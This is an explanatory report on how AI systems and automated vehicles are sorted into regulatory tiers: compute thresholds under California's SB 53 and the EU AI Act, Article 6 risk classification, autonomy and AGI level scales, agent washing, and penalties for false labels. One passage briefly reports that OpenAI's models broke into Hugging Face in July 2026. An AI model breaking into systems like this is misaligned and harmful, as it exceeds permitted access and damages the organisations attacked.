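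| 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The first two models differ by about 13% in training text, which nobody would expect to separate a safe model from a dangerous one. Any numerical cut-off has this problem, including speed limits, which drivers still find useful.

The formula is only an approximation. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should count only the active ones. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use more computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, explains that California also counts these later stages. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the first stage and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would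 therefore have a frontier model, though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

Legislators had good reasons to accept these imperfections. A developer cannot lower its compute figure by testing the model badly, as it can with a capability score. Computation on this scale is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds give the law a clear and narrow scope, but that its definition of a frontier model could be improved.

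### How better algorithms put models in the wrong tier

A fixed computation threshold doesn't work because the ability that a given amount of computation produces keeps rising as developers find better training methods, model designs and data. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much of the improvement in models came from better software by combining the trend in their capabilities with data on how much computation each one used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year, which means a developer can reach last year's level of ability with about a sixth of the computation.

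Suppose training a model with a certain ability took slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute required fell sixfold each year, it would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that. New models with that ability could fall below California's threshold in the first year and the EU's in the second, without being any less dangerous. To keep a threshold at the same level of ability, legislators would have to divide it by six every year.

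Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to figures that Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The figures undermine a previously reasonable argument that leading companies spend their efficiency gains on building stronger models, so the newest models stay above the compute threshold and only older abilities fall below it. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

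Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Without them, the figure would be hard to compare with California's threshold. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's largest recent models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10^26 and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably do not. If he is right, Claude Opus 4.6 was not a frontier model under Californian law, although Anthropic protected it under the ASL-3 standard and struggled to rule out that it had reached the threshold for automating AI research.

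The practical harm in Anthropic's case is probably small, because a company needs only one model above the compute threshold to count as a frontier developer, and Anthropic publishes system cards for its major models anyway. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic's disclosures about its other models would be voluntary. The law would not apply at all to a rival that used equally efficient methods and had no model above the threshold.

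Kaplan also disclosed that public estimates of the compute behind these Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders had been placing some of them in too high a tier. Because only the developer has the records, a compute label is in practice still self-classification, even though it looks more objective than a capability rating. If outsiders overestimate compute more for newer models than for older ones, researchers who rely on those estimates will also underestimate how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving.

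Other critics think compute thresholds cover too much. In October 2026, a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was circulating in Washington. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who attributed the draft to Anthropic, asked whether that figure was still the frontier and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will eventually train models above any fixed threshold.

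Sacks's complaint and the evidence from Anthropic are compatible. A startup with mediocre methods might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that nobody needs to worry about, while a leading laboratory uses 8 × 10^25 on one of the most capable models. A threshold of 10^25 would cover both models, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover neither. A threshold between the two would separate them, but only until the startup bought more computing power or the laboratory improved its methods.

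In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Better methods let a laboratory reach a lower loss with the same compute, so unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would not become outdated as methods improve. However, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

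### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. They see compute as a first filter that selects a small group of models for closer examination, with the final judgement based on better evidence. It is acceptable for the filter to select some harmless models if the next stage rules them out. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious problem, because nobody then examines it.

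The AI Act allows for correcting a model's tier when the compute threshold sets it too high or too low. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, and presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements.

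In the EU, then, training compute mainly determines who has to act first. Providers must notify the Commission about models above the compute threshold, but the Commission has to notice models below it and gather the evidence itself, and providers have little reason to volunteer any. The Commission can therefore use its power to designate models to correct misclassification only if it keeps track of models that providers haven't reported.

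California's officials have less room to correct the tier, and nobody can add a particular model that falls below its threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the Legislature can make them. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, according to the State Assembly's analysis, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

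When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, he warned that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

A model can be in the right tier and still not trigger the duties that matter. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state found that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This request concerns when the duties begin, so changing the law's compute threshold would not address it.

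State officials in California now want to rely less on developers' own decisions. In November 2026, the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under its recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. If the Legislature adopted standards for every developer, putting a model in the wrong compute tier would matter less, because models below the compute threshold would no longer be entirely unregulated.

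### Sorting by use under Article 6

The AI Act sorts other AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6 sets the rules for whether a system is high-risk.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check that the product meets those rules. One example is diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device.

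The second way concerns sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The list covers only particular uses within each area. For example, it includes programs that filter job applications but not programs that order stationery for the personnel department.

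Many summaries of the Act add a "limited-risk" tier for systems such as chatbots, whose makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. These transparency duties apply alongside any others, although the name suggests a step between low and high risk. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can be both limited-risk and high-risk, so the "limited-risk" label alone doesn't mean that a system is exempt from the high-risk duties. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) presents a classification tool for companies that allows for this overlap.

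### The exemptions a provider can claim

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) lists four situations in which this exemption applies, and a system needs to fit only one.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Spotting duplicate job applications |
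| It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Polishing the wording of a completed document |
| It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from the usual pattern |
| It prepares material for a later assessment | Indexing or translating files |

A system that profiles people qualifies for none of the four exemptions, so it is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work.

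A company that sells three recruitment tools would first classify each one itself. The first tool removes duplicate applications and qualifies for the exemption as a narrow procedural task. The second gives each applicant a score, which is profiling, so it is high-risk. The third writes a short summary of each CV for recruiters. The company could call this preparation for a human assessment, but a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification may determine who gets an interview. If the summary also comments on how well the applicant suits the job, it begins to look like profiling.

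No authority has to approve an exemption in advance. The provider writes down its assessment before selling the system, registers the system in an EU database and hands over the assessment if a national authority asks for it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration of exempted systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU rules. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep the requirement, and the amendment that took effect in July 2026 appears to keep it. Without registration, the only record of an exemption would be in the provider's files, and an authority would have to learn about the system some other way before it could ask for the assessment.

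### Intended purpose and design intent

Classification under Article 6 depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider must describe clearly and unambiguously, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. Identical software can therefore correctly carry different labels when its intended purpose differs, as it can under J3016 when the design intent differs.

The AI Act is stricter than J3016 about what counts as evidence of a system's intended purpose. Its definition covers the provider's instructions, technical documents, sales material and promotional statements. A company that advertises a tool for choosing whom to hire could not rely on a line in the manual calling it a document organiser. Tesla could describe its software one way to the California DMV and another way to buyers partly because J3016 has no comparable list.

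Customers can also change a system's tier. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants changes its intended purpose and takes on the legal duties of a provider. Even if the original maker classified the chatbot correctly, the employer may not realise that it must now classify the adapted system.

### How many systems are hard to classify

The best-known attempt to apply the AI Act's rules to a large set of systems came before the Act was final. *AI Act* (2023) describes how appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, and its partner companies classified 106 systems from a public library of business uses. For each system, they asked whether it met the Act's definition of AI, whether it fell within the Act's scope, whether it was prohibited and whether it was high-risk.

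| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

Between 18% and 58% of the systems could be high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while most of the accounting and finance systems were unclear.

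Most of the doubt came from a few undefined terms, such as "safety component". A predictive maintenance system warns that a machine will soon fail, but it often isn't part of that machine, so the classifiers could not tell whether it was a component. They also did not know whether software counted as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the software failed. In employment, they could not distinguish allocating a task from recommending one. In law enforcement, they were unsure about companies legally required to look for crime, such as banks checking for money laundering.

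The 40% figure is a poor estimate of how often providers would be unsure today. appliedAI used drafts of the Act from 2021 and 2022, and its classification did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3). The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that thin descriptions of some systems also contributed to the unclear results. Providers know much more about their own products than a short public description contains. But the exemptions give them new terms to interpret, such as "narrow procedural task".

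*Risky Business Safe Bets*, a later study of German AI startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 startups, or 11%, a far smaller share than in the 2023 study. Of the other 559, it classified 142 as high-risk, 147 as having transparency duties and 270 as low-risk. The high-risk share of the whole group is therefore between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the unclear startups are high-risk. That range is much narrower than in 2023, but all of it lies above the Commission's original estimate. Because the earlier sample consisted of business uses of AI rather than startups, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from clearer law.

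Specialists did the classifying in both of those studies, but Schnitzer and colleagues watched how employees of an industrial company with more than 100,000 staff applied the rules to AI. They built a web tool that turned the Act into a sequence of questions, with explanations and worked examples, and two legal experts checked it. Eleven employees used the tool on real projects while researchers observed, and another 67 used it alone. The employees had trouble with the legal definitions and the scope of the law, and clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably. Employees of a small firm without a legal department might struggle more.

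Some of these difficulties may lead companies to overstate a system's risk. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class to be safe, and had heard that some avoided AI projects that might be high-risk. It also found that European officials would place most of the unclear cases in the lower class. Its prediction about companies was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because a company in doubt can now claim an exemption and write down its reasons, which costs much less than meeting the high-risk duties.

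### The Commission's guidelines and the delayed duties

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. The Commission intends them for both national authorities and companies, so that they interpret the article the same way. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

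The guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. A provider that disagrees with one of the examples can still classify its system differently, but would be wise to record a good reason.

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties that come with a high-risk classification, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems put on the market before those dates will mostly escape the duties unless their makers significantly change the design, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Until December 2027, a company that wrongly exempts its recruitment software does not breach the high-risk requirements, so regulators cannot learn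 from enforcement how often providers misclassify their own systems.

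## Autonomy and AGI levels in AI marketing

Companies sell AI products as "agents" or "fully autonomous", and some now refer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental tasks people do). Buyers can't use the legal tiers for computation and intended use to check whether such a description is accurate. Researchers have proposed scales for generality and autonomy, partly inspired by the SAE levels, but sellers don't have to use them. A seller can therefore avoid false statements and still be vague about how much a product does without human help.

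### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

The best-known scale, from a Google DeepMind team, rates AI systems on performance and generality (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023, *Position*). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, classed as narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
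|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None |
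| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks rather than on its best ones. In September 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was Emerging at most other tasks, so they called it "Emerging AGI". That name is convenient for marketers because it applies the word "AGI" to a chatbot that was only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most tasks.

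Autonomy has its own scale, from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, "AI as an Agent". More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to allow. Separating capability from autonomy helps prevent the common mistake of treating the SAE levels as a measure of skill rather than a division of work.

Morris and colleagues don't say who should assign the levels. They placed the examples in the grid themselves, called the placements approximate, and suggested that developers report each model's mixture of levels in its documentation. They also proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks count towards generality. They didn't set the share of those tasks a system must pass, but thought it should probably be very high, though less than 100%.

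The percentiles therefore look more exact than they are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on this scale, notes that existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the levels have no fixed revision procedure, and that certification and the choice of benchmarks remain tied to Google DeepMind, which develops models the scale would rate. Other researchers find the choice between narrow and general too crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality instead.

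### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shared a five-level scale with its employees. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, the last of which means AI that can do the work of an organization. Quartz reported that OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first level and close to the second.

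OpenAI was thus assigning its own level, and the reported definitions are each a phrase or a sentence long and include no tests. The most concrete detail is that an "agent" can act for its user for "several days", but the definition doesn't specify how hard the work must be or how often the agent may fail.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI falls on the scale, since building it is central to OpenAI's mission but no stage is called AGI. An AI that could run a whole organization would probably qualify as AGI, but it is unclear whether an "innovator", which can aid in invention, would.

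### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to work without the user. They illustrate the levels with a request to research how generative AI has affected the US economy:

- **Level 1, operator:** The user plans the research, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report.
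- **Level 2, collaborator:** The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant:** The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- **Level 4, approver:** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step.
- **Level 5, observer:** The user can watch the agent's activity log and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

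As with the SAE levels, an agent's level depends more on how the developer designed it than on how capable it is. A highly capable agent is still at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, rather than the developer, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and a written argument, and the outside body would run its own tests. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate.

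For evidence, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". Testers set a pass mark and first let the agent work alone. If it fails, the testers repeat the tasks with gradually more help. With a pass mark of 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone, 72% when a user approves its actions and 85% when the user also gives advice would be at Level 3.

This test doesn't fully separate autonomy from ability. With easier tasks, the same agent might score 80% alone and be rated Level 5 with no change to its design. A weak agent that gives its user no way to intervene would be Level 5 by design but fail the Level 5 test. A certificate would therefore have to state which tasks the testers used.

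Companies have begun to use the levels without the certificates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies agents that organisations build internally, uses all five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

The three scales use the same numbers for different things.

| Number | Morris and colleagues (autonomy) | OpenAI | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
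| 1 | AI as a tool | Chatbots | User as operator |
| 2 | AI as a consultant | Reasoners | User as collaborator |
| 3 | AI as a collaborator | Agents | User as consultant |
| 4 | AI as an expert | Innovators | User as approver |
| 5 | AI as an agent | Organizations | User as observer |

An "agent" is at Level 3 on OpenAI's scale and Level 5 on Google DeepMind's, and can be at any level on Feng and colleagues'. Buyers therefore learn little from an advertisement for a "Level 3 agent" unless the company names the scale.

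### What developers disclose about their agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They called definitions of AI agents "nebulous" and did not choose one. They assigned each agent a range on Feng's scale based on public documents and demonstrations, without testing its behavior. They invited the developers to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

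Chat assistants mostly operated at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at Levels 1 or 2 while a customer set up an agent, and often at Levels 3 to 5 once it was running. ChatGPT Agent alone covered Levels 2 to 4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of a product that spans several levels may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions on websites. A single autonomy label for the whole product would hide this range, just as one SAE level for a whole car hides the differences between its features.

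The developers disclosed much less about safety than about features. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, rather than one for the underlying model. Four agents that could act autonomously had no documented way to stop them, though even Level 5 on Feng's scale includes an off switch. The developers may have done safety work they didn't publish, but a buyer can't check it.

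Critics use "agent washing" to mean selling an ordinary chatbot or a scripted program as an agent. The term follows "AI washing". *The First Real Test* (2026), a guide to recent fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, traces "AI washing" to "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental benefits.

Agent washing is hard to prove because "agent" is defined so broadly. Feng and colleagues cite a standard AI textbook in which an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. Staufer and colleagues set a stricter test for their index, requiring a system to make at least three tool calls (uses of outside software) reliably on its own, working from a general goal. A customer-service program that follows a fixed script would fail this test, but its maker could still call it an agent without lying because it fits the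 textbook definition.

Sellers who use vague labels may still face action from regulators. In the California case against Tesla, the judge found the ambiguous name "Autopilot" unlawful because of what a reasonable person could believe it meant. A regulator could apply the same test to "autonomous agent", but would have to show what buyers expect of a product newer and less familiar than a car.

### The Nate case

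An automation claim is much easier to check when it includes a number. The shopping app Nate let customers buy from online retailers with one tap, supposedly using AI to complete the checkout. In April 2025, US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against its founder, Albert Saniger. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he told investors the app could buy things "without human intervention".

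In February 2020 an employee of one investor asked Saniger how often a human had to intervene. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Complaint* (2025), he replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021 a Nate employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Prosecutors put it at "effectively zero percent" and say he restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. The SEC says he raised over $42 million.

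Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). His lawyers could argue that the figures in his emailed answer were hypothetical, because he said he was considering "the automation piece only" and assuming that Nate's users represented the entire world. But the employee had asked about the failure rate "today", and 93% is far from zero on any reading. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers describe this as the first case over AI disclosures to move towards trial instead of a settlement. In June 2026 the criminal case was still at an early stage, with a conference set for 5 November.

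The scales for AI would classify Nate very differently. On Morris and colleagues' scale, a service in which people do the work is at Level 0. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a tester who looked only at the user's role could have placed Nate at Level 4 or 5, because its customers only had to tap a button. Feng and colleagues' definition covers software systems, so a call centre shouldn't count, but a tester would have to know about the call centre to rule it out. The SEC alleges that Nate's engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure that purchases went through.

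Other recent cases concern technology that allegedly did not exist or that the seller never used as promised. In September 2025 the SEC sued the owners of a Las Vegas firm that had raised $4.7 million from more than 140 investors by claiming to trade with automated bots, which the SEC said did not really exist (Bloomberg Government, 2025). In May 2026 the SEC charged Nathan Fuller, a Texas man who had allegedly raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising to use "proprietary AI-based trading bots" (SEC, 2026).

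The courts in these cases don't have to decide how independent a program must be to count as autonomous. The SEC can compare a stated rate with company records, or show that there were no bots. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". That is sensible legal advice, but a company could also follow it by leaving out the numbers, and then its customers would know less.

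### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said "I think we're there", but left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

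News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI or Brockman, one of its founders, had claimed that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributed the claim to the company. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI and that the view was Brockman's own. OpenAI gets much the same publicity either way, but it is less committed to the claim if it is Brockman's personal opinion.

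Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is "highly autonomous" and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Astra arguably meets the first condition, since it operates software directly and OpenAI had just rated it Critical for cyberattacks that need little human guidance.

To show that Astra meets the second part of the charter's definition, someone would have to list the work people are paid for and find that Astra does more than half of it better than they do. In the launch evidence that Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game, helped to improve a result about prime numbers and set records on several science and medical tests. OpenAI also said Astra could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These examples are impressive, but they don't show what share of paid work Astra does better than people. Fried added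 that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do such tasks in practice without critical errors. The launch evidence therefore neither established nor refuted Brockman's claim under the charter's definition.

The result also depends on whether physical work counts. If it does, a model that only operates computers has little chance of outperforming humans at most paid work. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. They matched the charter's definition to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Their Competent level, which they consider the best match for many other definitions, requires only the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. Astra is a more plausible candidate for that level, but nobody can settle whether it qualifies without an agreed set of tasks.

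Constantin gives a looser definition from OpenAI: systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The definition doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, so almost no test result could disprove a claim based on it.

Under other definitions of AGI, its arrival dates would differ by years. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, whom Morris and colleagues discuss, argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. By that standard, Brockman's claim came about three years late. One definition listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is far stricter and requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, would not call Astra AGI.

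OpenAI treated its two labels for Astra differently that week. It had a written definition of "Critical", and it published test results and made a formal decision that required it to add safeguards. The "AGI" label was an opinion from its president, and it created no new duties for the company.

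## What makes accurate self-classification likely

A maker is likely to put its product in the right tier if it can tell which tier that is and gains nothing by claiming another. Penalties and audits can remove the gain. Clear definitions help with both conditions, because vague ones make honest mistakes more common and false labels harder to prove.

### When a false label pays

Let V be what a maker gains from a false label, p the chance that somebody detects it, and L the penalty. If the maker keeps the gain even when caught, the false label doesn't pay when

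p × L ≥ V

Economists have analysed law-breaking this way since Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*. A smaller penalty is enough if the maker also loses the gain when caught, for example because it has to refund its customers. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the condition for this case. Leaving out the cost of preparing the reports, it is

p × (V + L) ≥ V

Suppose a maker would gain $40 million by misclassifying its system, and the chance of detection is 25%. To remove the expected profit, the penalty must be at least $160 million if the maker keeps the gain when caught, and at least $120 million if it has to give the gain up.

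California's SB 53 sets far lower penalties for AI developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million during drafting, according to the California State Assembly. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That averages about $75,000 a minute, so the maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Even if detection were certain, one such fine would deter only false labels worth less than $1 million. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court found 100 of them, the maximum would be $100 million, or about 22 hours of revenue.

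Revenue is only a rough guide to what OpenAI could gain from a false label, because most of it doesn't depend on how the company rates any one model. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The gain is what OpenAI would earn with the false rating minus what it would earn with the true one, plus any savings on safeguards. If a false rating let it release a model a week early, and the model added 5% to that week's revenue, the gain would be about $38 million before costs. The gain could also be much larger than a week's sales, because OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing and a delayed model might lower its valuation.

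Suspending sales costs a large company more than a small one, unlike a fixed fine. The judge in Tesla's case recommended a 30-day suspension, which is about 8% of a year's sales in California if buyers don't wait or buy in another state. Thirty days of OpenAI's revenue would be about $3.3 billion, more than 3,000 times SB 53's maximum fine. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the name "Autopilot", but it kept any money the name had earned during the years the case took. A company that expects the same treatment can use a misleading label until a regulator objects.

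A large penalty may also fail to deter a company that is short of money. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), submitted to Congress, describes a huge incentive for self-driving companies to cut corners and "bet on getting lucky" until the next round of funding. A start-up that will close without that funding has little reason to fear a fine two years later.

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty. Durlauf and Nagin find very substantial evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime, but little evidence that harsher punishment has a strong effect. Their evidence concerns crime and policing, and a company with a legal department may behave more as the formula predicts.

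A regulator can raise the chance of detection without auditing everyone equally. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents a model in which the chance of an audit depends on what the agent reports. For tier labels, a regulator could concentrate on claims that a vehicle is Level 2 or that an AI model is just below High, because a maker would use those claims to avoid duties.

Lawmakers can also reduce the gain from claiming a lower tier by making the difference in duties between tiers smaller. If Level 2 features that drive through cities had some of the duties that California attaches to Level 3, a company would avoid fewer duties by claiming Level 2.

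### Observable criteria instead of stated intent

Penalties work only if somebody can show that a label is false, which is difficult when the label depends on the maker's intentions. Criteria that outsiders can observe make this easier. *California SB 53* (2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them. Training compute is easier for developers to assess in advance than for outsiders to verify, since the developers hold the records.

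Even a definition that doesn't depend on intent can be hard to apply. In an article on ambiguities in J3016, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses cars that stop themselves after a failure. J3016 covers a stop that a partly disabled driving system carries out, but not one that the rest of the vehicle carries out after the system has failed completely. To apply this distinction, whoever classifies the vehicle has to decide where the driving system ends, and the Center asks whether it includes a brake actuator. The speaker in SAE International's interview about the 2021 edition called the document "internally clear and consistent" for people who take the time to read it. That can be true even if some cases remain hard to classify.

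For labels based on use, such as those in the EU's AI Act, a regulator could compare the declared use with the actual one. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a penalty that is lowest, on average, when a company declares its true mix of uses. Suppose a company says that its tool spends 90% of its time translating files and 10% ranking job applicants, but the true split is 60% and 40%. The extra penalty is the sum of the squared errors, 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, multiplied by an amount the regulator sets. If that amount is 100 times the value of being certified, a company with two uses cannot gain by misstating the split by more than about 7 percentage points.

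This scheme barely penalizes small misstatements, since an error of 5 points adds only 0.005 times the set amount. Even a truthful company pays something, because no declared mix can predict each individual use, so a regulator would probably have to refund the unavoidable part. The regulator would also need records of how customers use the tool, which may be confidential.

### Koopman's four categories

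Koopman's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (2022) replaces the six SAE levels with four categories based on the driver's role. He added one of them, for test vehicles, partly to close the Level 2 loophole.

| Category | The human's job | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Drives and keeps steering | The driver, as in a conventional car |
| Supervised automation | Watches the road, intervenes and makes the turns | The driver, unless the car is defective |
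| Autonomous operation | None | The automation |
| Vehicle testing | A trained safety driver prevents dangerous behaviour | The organisation running the test |

In his testimony the following year, Koopman specified that the manufacturer should answer for a car that drives itself.

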